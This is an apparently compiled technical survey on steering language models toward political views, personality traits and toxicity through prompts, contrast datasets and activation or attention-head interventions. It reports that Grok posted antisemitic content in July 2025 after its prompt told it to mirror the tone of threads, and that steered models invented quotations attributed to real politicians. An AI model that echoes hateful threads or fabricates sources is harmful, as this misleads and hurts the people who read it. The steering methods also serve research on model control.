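Toxicity data mostly come from real online comments rather than text written for researchers. The best-known Jigsaw dataset has about 160,000 training comments from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles. Each comment, such as one editor calling another an idiot for undoing a change, has a yes or no for each of six labels: toxic, severely toxic, obscene, threat, insult and identity hate. Civil Comments is larger, with nearly two million comments from news websites. Its toxicity score is the share of raters who found a comment toxic, so researchers have to choose a cut-off for counting a comment as toxic.

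These comments are real but unpaired, so subtracting the average civil comment from the average toxic one compares insults in some arguments with calm remarks in others. The toxic set will probably contain more swearing, capital letters and mentions of minorities, who are frequent targets. A vector that includes these mentions could make a detoxified model avoid talking about minorities at all. Part of Civil Comments is labeled with the groups mentioned, so researchers can balance those mentions across the toxic and civil sets.

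PKU-SafeRLHF, from Peking University, controls for topic. It has about 265,000 question-and-answer pairs with safety labels, built from roughly 45,000 prompts, so a researcher can compare a safe and an unsafe answer to the same request. But the labels cover safety rather than civility. A courteous explanation of how to launder stolen money is unsafe without being toxic, and the safe answer to such a request is often a refusal. A vector built from these pairs may therefore change how often the model refuses but barely affect how civil its answers are.

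A researcher can also weight the existing comments unequally instead of collecting better ones. Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan (2026) argue in *Steering by Influence* that averages over contrast sets include unrelated concepts and that a few tokens dominate them. Their method starts with a small set of sentence openings, each with two possible endings, one of which contains the concept. In their illustration, someone sees something tall and elegant through a window, and the endings are "striding giraffe" and "soaring cloud". They then compute how the model's parameters would have to change to favour the endings that contain the concept, counting each example equally.

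They then estimate, layer by layer, how much training on each text in the large dataset would push the model's weights that way. Texts with more influence count for more in calculating where to move the activations. A temperature setting controls how uneven this is, from every text counting equally to only one counting at all. On Jigsaw, this suppressed toxicity better than earlier methods of the same type, which weight all texts equally. However, the small set of openings and endings is itself contrast data. Any confound in it will affect the choice of comments, though the set is short enough for somebody to read through.

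### Personality: answers for both ends of a trait

For personality, researchers often had data for only one pole. Handa, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Personality as a Probe for LLM Evaluation*, started from a dataset of answers that were high in one of the Big Five traits. They had GPT-4.1 Mini write a low-trait counterpart to each, which doubled the dataset to 4,000 examples and 1,000 test items. Each pair answers the same question, so the topic cancels out, but differences in writing style may not, because the high-trait answers came from the earlier dataset and the low-trait ones from GPT-4.1 Mini. If GPT-4.1 Mini's answers have their own stylistic patterns, such as a common opening phrase, the vector will capture those patterns along with introversion or carelessness.

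In *BIG5-CHAT* (2024), a dataset of conversations, the intended difference between contrasting replies can be small. In one example, several replies answer the same line from a speaker called Sharif. The highly extraverted reply begins "Thanks, Sharif!" and the introverted one "Thanks, Sharif." The highly neurotic reply begins "Thanks, Sharif..." and the disagreeable one "Save it, Sharif." The reply high in openness begins exactly like the extraverted one. If such openings were typical, a vector for extraversion would mostly represent exclamation marks and would overlap with the one for openness.

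Handa and colleagues found that openness and conscientiousness overlapped. They kept only the clearest examples of openness, computed a second vector from the difference between open and conscientious answers, and combined it with the original openness vector. Even so, steering Gemma 2 2B raised the openness score by only 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.64 for extraversion. They point out that language models already tend to be open, which leaves less room for an increase. The second vector points from conscientiousness towards openness, so using it presumably also makes the model less conscientious. The other four traits did not get this correction, so the procedure differed between axes.

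*Facet-Level Persona Control by Trait-Activated Routing with Contrastive SAE for Role-Playing LLMs* (2026) tries to prevent such overlaps when the texts are written. It divides each Big Five trait into six facets, such as assertiveness within extraversion, and lists the behaviours that mark each end. A model places these behaviours in everyday scenes, such as group work or receiving feedback. It writes a text that expresses the facet, then changes as few words as possible to reverse the behaviour, so the two texts differ little in length, topic or style. Minimal edits work less well for political argument, because the case for a flat tax shares few sentences with the case against it. PersonalityEdit, another personality dataset, is mainly for methods that edit weights.

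### Values: 26,000 items and a circle

Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026) assembled 26,428 contrast items for *Steering Geometry*, covering 20 values that divide Schwartz's original ten more finely. Each item has a question, a value, a positive answer that expresses the value and an answer meant to be neutral about it. Most items come from a collection of 9,324 real arguments that crowdworkers had labelled with values. Software turned each argument's conclusion into a question and used the supporting reason as the positive answer. Gemma 4 wrote the neutral answer. In an invented example for the value of protecting nature, the question could be whether a country should ban whaling. The positive answer would be that whales deserve protection, and the neutral one that existing quotas already deal with the problem.

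Abootorabi and colleagues took unusual care to avoid confounds. They kept the generated answers close in length to the human ones (26.8 tokens on average, against 22.2) and had Gemma use six kinds of reply to avoid a uniform style. They also checked 100 generated answers by hand and judged 89 valid. Most of the other 11 either still expressed the value or were too similar to the human answer.

One confound seems to remain. The positive answers all support the proposal, while the six kinds of reply all object to it, by questioning its cost, factual basis, past results, side effects or necessity, or the relevance of the value. A vector could therefore capture the difference between supporting a proposal and objecting to it. This would raise its score on every value, because in the steering test the model chooses between a supporting answer and an objecting one.

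#### What the vectors for 20 values look like

Schwartz's circle predicts how similar any two steering vectors should be. With 20 values spaced 18 degrees apart, two values that are $k$ steps apart on the circle should have a similarity of

$$T = \cos(18^\circ \times k).$$

Neighbouring values should have a similarity of 0.95 and opposite values −1. Abootorabi and colleagues subtracted the average of all 20 vectors from each one, which should also remove most of what the vectors share, such as the contrast between supporting and objecting. They then computed the rank correlation between the actual and predicted similarities for all 190 pairs of values.

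In the untuned version of Qwen3.5-9B, vectors made by simple averaging had a correlation of 0.46 with the theory, compared with 0.22 for the model's raw activations. The best method, which first breaks the activations down into more specific features, reached 0.51. Three methods that train a vector directly to make the model choose the right answers scored between 0.03 and 0.12, too low to distinguish from chance. But two of these three improved the model's choices by 9 to 10 percentage points, not far below the 12 points from averaging, so a vector can produce the desired answers without resembling the model's own representation of the value.

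On Llama 3.1 8B, the trained vectors also had no clear relation to the circle, but they were much weaker there, improving the model's choices by 6 to 7.5 points, compared with about 18 for averaging. The claim that the two families of vectors steer equally well therefore rests mainly on the Qwen results.

The results held up when Abootorabi and colleagues used fresh examples and when they had a model paraphrase all the questions and answers, so the wording is unlikely to have produced the circle. Shared examples are harder to rule out as a cause. Many arguments are labelled with several values, and if neighbouring values often share an argument, their vectors will be similar partly because they come from the same texts. When Abootorabi and colleagues favoured arguments with a single label, the correlation for averaging on Qwen fell from 0.46 to 0.32, and the correlation for the raw activations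 fell from 0.22 to 0.12. Only about half the arguments in this test had one label, so the test reduced the overlap but did not remove it.

The circle also affects spillover. With the methods based on averages, steering towards one value tended to raise compatible values and lower opposing ones, as the theory predicts. With the trained vectors, the effects on other values did not follow this pattern. This favours averaging if the aim is to simulate a traditional voter, because conformity and security rise along with tradition in people too. For someone who wants to change only one value, the same changes are side effects, and more careful pairing would not remove them because they are part of how the model represents the concept.

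The instruction-tuned version of Qwen had a weaker circle, with a correlation of 0.24 for simple averaging. Spillover is therefore probably less predictable when steering a chat model than when steering the untuned model.

### Letting models write the data

All of these datasets required somebody to find, label or design the texts for one particular axis. The persona-vectors recipe of Chen and colleagues, which PERSONA applied to the Big Five, replaces most of that work with a description of the trait, such as "excessive agreeableness and flattery" for sycophancy. From this, a strong language model writes the opposed instructions and the questions. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, also explains most of the recipe, which continues in three steps:

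1. The model that the researcher wants to steer answers the questions under both kinds of instruction.
2. An LLM judge scores each answer for the trait. Chen and colleagues keep an answer only if it scores above 50 out of 100 under an instruction to show the trait, or below 50 under an instruction to suppress it.
3. The researcher averages the activations over the tokens of each answer, computes the difference between the two sets as usual, and picks the layer where the resulting vector steers most strongly.

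This removes the need to find and label texts. It also solves two problems with the hand-built sets. Both sides answer the same questions, so their topics are largely the same, and the same model writes both, so they don't differ in authorship. The method also extends easily to new traits. *Steering at the Source* (2026) uses the same evaluation set-up for six of them, including malice, humour and chronic helplessness.

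The contrast data reflect how the generating models portray the trait, which may be a caricature, and the filter can make this worse. Suppose, as in the tax example, that 70% of the right-wing answers are angry. If the judge treats anger as a sign of right-wing views, it might pass 90% of the angry answers but only 50% of the calm ones. Angry answers would then make up 81% of the remaining answers ($0.63 / 0.78$). The filter usefully removes answers that ignored the instruction, but it cannot remove a feature that the judge mistakes for the trait.

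There is good but limited evidence that model judges are reliable. In *PERSONA*, three human experts rated 200 steered responses for personality. Their consensus correlated above 0.87 with the scores of both GPT-4.1-mini, the regular judge, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had played no part in the original scoring. GPT-4.1-mini's scores are therefore unlikely to reflect only its own quirks. But the experts and the models could also agree because they share a stereotype. For politics, a more convincing check would be to ask conservatives whether the "conservative" answers sound like them, and progressives whether the "progressive" ones do.

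The description also has to specify the opposite pole. This hardly matters for extraversion. PERSONA built separate vectors for "outgoing" and "solitary", and Lambert reports a cosine similarity of −0.84 between them, so suppressing one is nearly the same as eliciting the other. But a model told to suppress left-wing opinions may become neutral. The vector would then run from neutral to left, and subtracting it may not produce right-wing arguments. For ideology, it is safer to ask for both left-wing and right-wing answers and contrast them.

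Toxicity is probably the hardest of the three axes for this recipe. A model with safety training may refuse to write abuse, or write something so mild that the judge discards it, and the few answers left may come only from questions that happened to bypass the training. A researcher can generate the toxic side with a less restricted model, but then the two sides again come from different sources. Labelled comments from real people avoid the refusals, but the toxic and non-toxic comments also differ in topic and vocabulary.

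## Steering with instructions

The simplest way to steer a model is to tell it how to behave. Developers usually do this in the system prompt, a text that the model receives before the conversation starts and that users often don't see. Instructions take little effort to set up, so they are the sensible first method to try and the baseline that other methods should outperform. The procedure is the same for ideology, toxicity and personality.

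*Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025) compared prompts, fine-tuning and vectors added to the activations as ways to steer personality. Prompts had the largest effect on answers to a Big Five questionnaire.

### Twelve political framings on the 8values test

In *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (May 2026), Bućan, Sočec and colleagues tested how far a system prompt can shift the political positions of seven commercial models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.3. They wrote personas for four directions (economic left, economic right, libertarian and authoritarian) at three intensities, from moderate to radical. Each persona is a paragraph of 70 to 250 words, addressed to the model in the form "You believe...". Each model took the 8values test ten times under each of the 12 personas and ten times without one, giving 63,700 answers in total. Each answer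 had to be one of five labels, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

The persona explained 88% of the variance in the economic scores and 93% on the scale from tradition to progress. The choice of model explained only 2.5% and 0.7%, respectively, and differences in how models reacted to the same persona explained another 8% and 5%. Prompt length did not cause the persona's effect, at least for DeepSeek v3.1. A neutral persona as long as the radical ones moved it by 4 points out of 100, while the radical ones moved it by an average of 38.

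These shares depend heavily on the study's design. Extreme personas increase the total variance, so the same difference between two models becomes a smaller share of it. Bućan and colleagues cite an audit of 26 models that kept the persona fixed and varied the wording of the questionnaire. In that audit, the choice of model explained more than 90% of the variance.

#### Distance moved and distance from the target

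Bućan and colleagues measured how far each persona moved the models from their unsteered position and how far the models remained from the end of the scale they were supposed to reach. The averages for the radical personas were as follows.

| Persona | Distance moved | Distance left to the target |
|---|---|---|
| Economic right | 52.0 | 11.5 |
| Economic left | 37.8 | 7.9 |
| Authoritarian | 49.3 | 17.1 |
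| Libertarian | 25.5 | 27.3 |

Models are easier to steer to the economic right than to the left when measured by how far they move, but the left-wing persona worked better when measured by how close they end up to the target. Suppose a researcher steers two models towards a score of 0, and one goes from 70 to 30 while the other goes from 50 to 25. The first moved further (40 points against 25) but ended further from the target (30 points against 25). Six of the seven models in the audit started on the economic left, so a right-wing persona had to move them further. Reporting only the distance moved can therefore make models look easier to steer right just because they started on the left.

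Starting points don't explain everything, though. These prompts moved the models further toward authority than toward liberty, even though the models started near the middle of the test's liberty-authority scale, at about 56 out of 100. The radical authoritarian persona lowered their score to about 6, 89% of the way to the authority end. The radical libertarian persona raised it by 29 points, two-thirds of the way to the liberty end. Bućan and colleagues call this a difference of magnitude, since every persona moved the models in the intended direction.

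#### Saturation, neutral answers and refusals

Stronger wording sometimes had a weaker effect. Five of the seven models gave less left-wing economic answers under the radical left persona than under the intermediate one. Bućan and colleagues could not tell whether safety training, the persona's text or the questionnaire caused this. The questionnaire is a plausible cause, because the radical persona treats all wealth as theft, and a revolutionary might well reject mild reforms that a social democrat would support.

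The models rarely avoided taking sides under the radical left persona. They chose the neutral answer only 2% of the time, compared with 38% without a persona. But models differed widely in how often they were neutral without a persona, which makes it harder to compare how far personas moved them. Qwen3.6 Max Preview was neutral on 82% of questions and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on 6%. A model that starts out neutral has more room to move when a persona makes it take sides, which may partly explain why Qwen moved about as far as any model in the audit.

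Refusals also seemed rare, but the evidence is limited. Bućan and colleagues gave only DeepSeek an explicit option to refuse, and it did so in 5 of 420 answers under three radical personas.

#### Unusual combinations of views

Bućan and colleagues also tried personas that combined two positions, such as a free-market progressive or a left-wing traditionalist. All seven models got closer to the familiar combinations (left with progressive, right with traditional) than to the unusual ones, by 6 to 13 points. Other personas specified only economics and government, but the right-wing authoritarian one still moved every model to the traditional side of the society scale. This spillover happened with the most explicit steering method available. Some of it may come from the test, 8values, because a single statement can count towards several scales.

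### Two hundred thousand personas

Few real system prompts are political manifestos, and *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* tested much milder prompts. Seven open models took the Political Compass Test as each of 200,000 invented people, such as a Sri Lankan athletics coach, based on a short description of each person. Most results stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the compass, but they were more spread out in the larger models. The four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters covered 14% to 35% of the compass, while the three with 70 billion or more covered 37% to 49%. Size was not the only factor, as Llama 3.1 8B covered almost as much as Qwen2.5 72B.

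The answers also depended on the subject of the description, with business personas moving them to the economic right and history personas moving them to the left. Most of the shift came from a few statements on matters such as regulating companies and selling drinking water. Some descriptions were openly political, including one of a socialist historian, so the profession alone may not explain the shift. Still, a developer who gives a model a profession to make it sound friendlier or more expert should check whether doing so changes its political answers.

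In a second experiment, the researchers added the label "right-authoritarian" or "left-libertarian" to every description. The right-authoritarian label moved all seven models in the intended direction on both the economic and social scales, which run from −10 to 10. Llama 3.1 70B moved by 4.7 points economically and 7.2 socially. The left-libertarian label moved the same model by only 1.0 and 1.9 points, at least partly because it already scored as left-libertarian.

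Three of the four small models moved right on economics instead of left when given the left-libertarian label. Qwen2.5 7B moved 2.8 points to the right, further than the 1.6 points it moved under the right-authoritarian label. The cause may be the word "libertarian", which in American usage usually implies support for free markets, and a small model could easily give it more weight than "left". All three models also moved in the libertarian direction on the social scale, which fits this explanation but does not prove it. Anyone steering with a label should measure the result on each scale separately, and a fuller description of the intended views is probably safer than a label alone.

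### Political cues in a user's question

Users can also steer a model without meaning to. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) call this ideological mimicry, where the model shifts towards the political position that the user's words suggest. They tested ten models on ten contested topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia, and scored the answers on a five-point scale.

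One experiment changed only the vocabulary of a question, for example from "undocumented migrants" to "illegal immigrants". The average difference between the two versions was 0.74 points. The change reversed which side the model supported in 17% of pairs for the seven open-weight models and 4% for the three closed ones. Among the closed models, GPT-6 Luna reversed its position in 21% of pairs of multiple-choice questions, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so in less than 1%.

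Political assumptions in the question had a larger effect of 1.14 points. This figure is harder to interpret because the two versions of the question made different claims. A model can agree that immigration strains public services and that it helps the economy grow without contradicting itself, but the multiple-choice scoring would count those two answers as a shift.

Macmillan-Scott and colleagues also kept the question fixed and added a short biography of the user. Models gave more liberal answers to self-described liberals and more conservative answers to self-described conservatives. The gap ranged from 0.61 points for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 1.48 for Qwen 3.6 27B. The user's race, gender, age and education made little difference. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave too few usable answers to be included, and it more often failed to answer when the user was conservative.

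An operator's system prompt is only one of several influences on the political slant of an answer. A prompt that produces centrist answers to neutrally worded questions may not do so when the user uses a partisan term such as "illegal immigrants", so tests should include partisan wording from both sides.

### The Grok incident of July 2025

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly to people who tag it on the social network X. Over the weekend after 4 July 2025, xAI changed Grok's system prompt. According to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), the new prompt allowed Grok to make "politically incorrect" claims if it had good evidence for them, and instructed it to assume that media viewpoints were biased. Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (2025) reported that by the morning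 of 8 July, users were complaining that Grok had moved to the right.

That day, Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and wrote that people with surnames like "Steinberg" kept appearing in anti-white activism. When a user asked which historical figure could best deal with this, it named Adolf Hitler. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that Grok then justified the choice by describing how Hitler would round people up and send them to camps. xAI removed the "politically incorrect" instruction the same day and stopped Grok from replying.

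xAI later blamed a different change. In a statement quoted at length in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the company explained that a code update at about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July had accidentally added a set of old instructions. It had tested which lines caused the behaviour and identified three. They told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", that it should reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and that it should reply like a human and be engaging. The copy of the statement on *Groks instructies* adds that the underlying model had not changed and that xAI's other services using it were unaffected.

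None of these lines is an instruction to express hatred of Jews, and the added instructions even included one to stick to "truth-seeking and neutrality". The line about tone probably caused much of the harm, because it effectively turned every thread into a steering prompt. If the earlier posts were antisemitic, a reply that matched them would be too. The line about offending people removed a restraint on such replies, and the instruction to be engaging encouraged them. xAI similarly explained that Grok prioritized following the thread over answering responsibly or refusing.

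*@GrokSet* (2026), a collection of Grok's exchanges on X, contains a milder case of the same copying. A user asked Grok why a dead animal's feet moved in boiling water, then swore at it, and Grok replied with a sensible explanation full of swearing.

There are good reasons to doubt that xAI's explanation is complete. Some of the posts appeared without any hateful prompt, so copying a thread's tone cannot account for them. The historian Angus Johnston and others called the explanation disingenuous for this reason, according to the Ukrainian outlet Mezha. The "politically incorrect" instruction from the weekend was also still active for part of that time, so the two changes overlapped. The software developer Simon Willison pointed out that the line about offending people does not appear in the history of xAI's published prompts, so outsiders could not easily check the explanation.

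The New York Times later tested how xAI's changes had affected Grok's politics by asking it 41 survey questions under its past system prompts. By 11 July, more than half of the answers had moved to the right, mostly on government and the economy, while about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion, according to the passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* adds that a version of Grok for businesses, which ran without these instructions, gave much more neutral answers. The instructions therefore had strong but imprecise effects, making Grok toxic and moving its political answers in both directions.

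An instruction about one topic can also affect a model's answers on unrelated topics. In May 2025, somebody at xAI added, without authorisation, a line about "white genocide" in South Africa to Grok's prompt. Grok then brought the topic up in replies to questions about baseball and taxes.

### Strength and persistence

Instructions give only rough control over strength. A developer can ask for a "slightly" or "very" conservative model, but has to test how far each word moves it. In *Psychological Steering in LLMs*, extraversion rose steadily as the prompts asked for more of it, but in the 8values audit, asking for more left-wing views often produced fewer of them. The exact wording also matters. In the study of 200,000 personas, rephrasing the prompt moved the average position of Llama 3.1 70B by about 0.7 points, while reordering the answer options moved it by less than 0.1.

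The operator can set a steering vector's strength to any number. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) found that raising this number steadily increased the three personality traits it tested, and that negative values reduced them. The result covers only moderate strengths, because the researchers excluded any setting that worsened the model's perplexity by more than 50%.

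Other instructions can also override a steering instruction. Developers train models to give the system prompt priority over the user's messages, but *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) cites research showing that models do this unreliably in some conflicts, and that personas can drift under pressure during a conversation. Several programs for running AI agents have also failed to restore the system prompt when a user resumed an earlier session, leaving the model without its instructions.

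An operator can test for this before release by putting one persona in the system prompt and a conflicting one in a lower-priority message. *Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) uses this method with 100 pairs of personas. The model introduces itself, and an LLM judge evaluates the introduction. A political version would pair a left-wing system prompt with a user message telling the model to answer as a conservative.

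Steering a model's activations instead of its prompt does not necessarily solve the problem. In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025), explicit personality descriptions in the prompt consistently overrode steering vectors that pushed the other way.

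## Steering by adding a direction to activations

Someone who can alter a model's activations as it runs can steer it without changing the prompt. The most common method is to add a multiple of a steering vector to the residual stream. The arithmetic is the same for politics, personality and toxicity. Political answers and most personality traits have been fairly easy to shift, but toxicity has been much harder to induce.

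### From two sets of texts to a direction

Let $h_l(x)$ be the residual stream at layer $l$ for a text $x$, and let $P$ and $N$ be the sets of texts for the two poles. The steering vector is the difference of means:

$$v_l = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x\in P} h_l(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x\in N} h_l(x).$$

As the model generates each new token, the operator replaces the stream at that layer with

$$h_l' = h_l + \alpha v_l.$$

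A strength $\alpha$ of 1 moves the activation by the average distance between the poles, and a negative strength moves it in the opposite direction.

The residual stream in Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 numbers per token, but this example uses two. Suppose three left-wing texts produce the activations (−3, 1), (1, 1) and (5, 1), and three right-wing texts produce (1, 2), (5, 2) and (9, 2). The averages are (1, 1) and (5, 2), so the vector from left to right is (4, 1). If the model's activation is (2, 1) as it answers a question about tax, adding the vector with a strength of 0.5 changes the activation to (4, 1.5), and a strength of −0.5 changes it to (0, 0.5).

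Researchers compute the direction in different ways. Some record the activation at the last token of each text, while *PERSONA* averages over all the tokens of an answer. Some rescale the vector to length 1 before multiplying it, so a strength of 8 in one study may change the activations less than a strength of 2 in another. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) notes that personality directions typically come from questionnaire prompts, trait descriptions or the final tokens of responses. Kocielnik and colleagues found that a direction built from descriptions can change how a model describes itself without changing its decisions.

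### Steering individual attention heads

A more selective version leaves the residual stream alone and alters the outputs of some attention heads. Li and colleagues developed it in 2023 to make models more truthful, under the name inference-time intervention. For politics, it works as follows:

1. Run the model on left-wing and right-wing texts and record the output of every head.
2. Train a linear probe on each head's output to tell the two sides apart.
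3. Keep the $K$ heads whose probes are most accurate.
4. While the model writes, add a direction to the output of each of these heads.

For head $h$ in layer $l$, with average outputs $\mu^{(1)}$ and $\mu^{(0)}$ for the two sides, the direction and the change to the head's output $o$ are

$$\hat v_{l,h} = \frac{\mu^{(1)}_{l,h}-\mu^{(0)}_{l,h}}{\lVert \mu^{(1)}_{l,h}-\mu^{(0)}_{l,h}\rVert}, \qquad o_{l,h}' = o_{l,h} + \alpha\,\sigma_{l,h}\,\hat v_{l,h},$$

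where $\sigma_{l,h}$ is the standard deviation of the head's outputs along that direction. This factor is there because heads work on different scales. If one head's outputs typically vary by 0.1 and another's by 2, adding 1 to both would be an enormous push for the first and a mild one for the second. Multiplying by the standard deviation gives both the same relative push.

*Steering at the Source* chooses heads by how much each contributes to the steering vector of its whole attention layer, rather than by probe accuracy. It measures this as the dot product of the head's part with the total. In Qwen2.5-7B, the same three heads in layer 20 stood out for all six traits the paper tested. Steering these heads raised the trait scores substantially, and the text stayed more coherent than when the researchers steered the residual stream. So it may be enough to find the heads once per model instead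 of once per trait. But all six vectors came from the same persona recipe, so this might not hold for political views.

### A political direction in five languages

*Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues, 2025) gave the Political Compass Test to seven open models in 14 languages, with 11 wordings of the instruction in each language. Larger models generally scored further towards the libertarian left, and English answers were often among the furthest in that direction. Answers in Turkish, Slovenian, Polish and Persian did not always follow the trend.

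They then steered one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, using 1,280 texts for each side. The best probe, on a head in layer 30, was 90% accurate. They altered 256 of the model's 1,024 heads at a strength of 25. By the formula, this shifts each one by 25 standard deviations, far outside the normal range. In English, this moved the model's average position towards the chosen ideology under all 11 wordings.

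The English vectors also shifted answers in Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French, which suggests the model represents political leaning in partly the same way across languages. However, steering often made the model refuse to answer or give irrelevant answers. The table gives the average count of these responses at a steering strength of 25.

| Language | Unsteered | Steered to conservative | Steered to liberal |
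|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.4 |
| Slovenian | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.1 |
| French | 8.2 | 17.5 | 14.5 |
| Romanian | 2.9 | 25.6 | 4.5 |
| Turkish | 0.6 | 0.1 | 32.8 |

The test has only 62 propositions, so the steered position in Turkish or Romanian can depend heavily on which questions the model still answered. Slovenian gives the clearest evidence of transfer. Gurgurov and colleagues suggest that the amount of training data in each language may explain the differences, but this would not explain why the failures came mainly from steering left in Turkish but from steering right in Romanian.

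### A partisan direction from tweets

Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, looked for a direction that separates the two main US parties, using 190,491 tweets by members of Congress and, again, Llama 3.1 8B. When asked which party a tweet's author belonged to, the model was right 64.4% of the time. Probes on its residual stream did much better. The probe at layer 18 had an AUC of 0.945, meaning it gave a random Republican tweet a higher score than a random Democratic one 94.5% of the time. The average scores for the two parties were 1.94 standard deviations apart.

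These large effects measure how well the direction sorts tweets, not how far it moves the model's output. Tam tested its effect on output by giving the model 150 unfinished sentences and pushing its activations along the probe's direction by 15% to 30% of the activations' length. For "Medicare for All would", the left-steered model wrote about comprehensive insurance for every American, and the right-steered model wrote about "a nightmare for taxpayers". On a $15 minimum wage, the left-steered model cited an Economic Policy Institute study showing higher earnings, and the right-steered model cited a Cato Institute study showing costs to families.

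Steering also changed the model's answers to some questions that are not openly political. Asked for the best places to move to, the model suggested Austin, Portland, Denver and Seattle when steered left, and Oklahoma City, Omaha, Des Moines, Kansas City and Tulsa when steered right. Its advice on buying a car showed no partisan slant either way.

Tam calls the shifts systematic and predictable, but supports this with examples rather than a count of how many of the 150 completions shifted in the intended direction. Some of the examples did not. The left-steered model called adding justices to the Supreme Court a "grave threat" to democracy, while the right-steered one argued that a court of 13 would be constitutional, the reverse of the parties' usual positions. Both models opposed repealing Obamacare.

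The choice of data may be partly responsible. The tweets are not paired by topic, so the direction can also reflect what each party talks about. Tam analyzed the direction with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into more specific features. One of the strongest Republican features responded to tweets about the tax authority, immigration enforcement, censorship and energy, and one of the strongest Democratic features responded to tweets about voting rights.

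Steering also made the model invent sources. Even at the lowest steering strength, it attributed a made-up quotation and tax figure to a real Republican congressman. Tam found many such fabrications, usually attributed to someone who fitted the direction of steering. A political questionnaire would not reveal this, because it records only whether the model agrees or disagrees.

### Why reading a trait differs from changing it

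Tam also tried the difference of means as a classifier, but its AUC at the same layer was only 0.715. The probe's higher AUC doesn't necessarily make its direction better for steering, and the two-number example shows why. The second number in that example is always 1 for left-wing texts and 2 for right-wing ones, so a probe can classify every text correctly using only that number. The difference of means, (4, 1), depends mostly on the first number, which varies a lot within each side, so it ranks the right-wing text above the left-wing one in only eight of the nine possible pairs.

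Now suppose that the later layers choose their words mainly from the first number. Adding (0, 1) takes an activation from the left-wing side of the probe's boundary to the right-wing side, so the probe reports a complete conversion, but the text hardly changes. Adding (4, 1) does change it. More generally, if the activations for both sides are normally distributed with the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the best linear classifier is

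$$w = \Sigma^{-1} v,$$

where $v$ is the difference of means. Multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1}$ reduces the weight of anything that varies a lot within each side. This is the right thing to do for classification, but it says nothing about which parts of the activation affect the answer. A probe may even rely on a by-product of the trait that later layers ignore.

Experiments on personality fit this account. *Not Neurotic Enough!* (Sheta, ICML 2026 workshop) compared three ways of steering the Big Five traits in small instruction-tuned Llama models. Activation addition, which uses the difference of means, was the only method that reliably raised and lowered all five traits. Probe steering and directional ablation had partial effects at best. *The Steerable Self*, which appears to describe the same comparison, reports that activation addition raised the average judge score by about 25% at the best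 layer. The other two methods did not reliably shift behaviour, even though their peak layers were the same.

Ablation has a further limitation. It removes the activation's component along a unit vector $\hat v$:

$$h' = h - (h\cdot \hat v)\,\hat v.$$

Ablation removes the activations' component along a direction, whatever its initial value, and has no strength setting whose sign could be reversed. If an agreeable model's activations usually have a positive component along the agreeableness direction, ablation may make the model less agreeable but cannot make it more so. Ablation can also leave other traces of the trait. When Tam ablated the partisan direction, the model gave a neutral description of Bernie Sanders but still called Medicare for All "a step back for patient care".

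Probe directions do sometimes work, as Tam's examples show. The formula also helps explain why, because $w$ always points at least slightly the same way as $v$, so a large enough push along $w$ also moves the activation some distance from one average towards the other. The outcome can also depend on the task. In *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, Zhang (2026) trained probes on attention heads to predict US legislators' positions from their voting records, then steered three models with the probe weights. The direction worked robustly when the models judged political bias in texts, but its effects on simulated voting were asymmetric, which Zhang attributes to safety training. The difference of means is the safer default for steering, and high probe accuracy should not count as evidence that a direction can control a model's behaviour.

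### Choosing a layer for each trait

A steering vector exists at every layer, so researchers have to choose where to add it. The best layer for steering may differ from the layer where a probe works best. Tam's probe was most accurate at the last layer, but no later layers would process a change made there. Tam chose layer 18 because the direction was already stable there and 13 layers followed.

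In *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025) automated the choice of layer for each of the Big Five personality traits. They gave the model neutral prompts, added a tiny push at each layer in turn, and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed and how often the most likely token changed. The most responsive layer became the fixed layer for that trait. For each new prompt, they also found the layer where a push changed the output most. The final method steers at both layers, with 80% of the weight on the fixed one.

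The table shows results for Llama 3 8B. Each number is the average trait rating (on a scale from 1 to 5) when steering up minus the average when steering down.

| Trait | Fixed layer only | Prompt-specific layer only | Both layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 1.05 | 0.10 | 1.20 |
| Conscientiousness | 1.34 | 1.50 | 2.80 |
| Extraversion | 1.50 | 1.40 | 3.00 |
| Agreeableness | 1.72 | 1.70 | 3.20 |
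| Neuroticism | 1.75 | 0.20 | 3.00 |
| Average | 1.47 | 0.98 | 2.64 |

On the smaller Gemma 3 4B, the averages in the same order were 2.06, 1.8 and 2.8, so the combination was still best, but by a smaller margin. Bhandari and colleagues suggest that the prompt-specific layer makes such a difference with only 20% of the weight because a small push at a sensitive layer affects the first words of the answer, which then influence everything that follows. Giving this layer more than 30% made the steering weaker.

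This procedure makes choosing a layer a fixed step that anyone can repeat for a new trait, although the resulting layer may differ. But the tests measure how much the output changes, not whether it changes as intended, so a layer where adding the direction only scrambles the next word would score well. For politics or toxicity, it would be sensible to check the chosen layer with a judge or classifier for that trait.

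### Adding and subtracting traits

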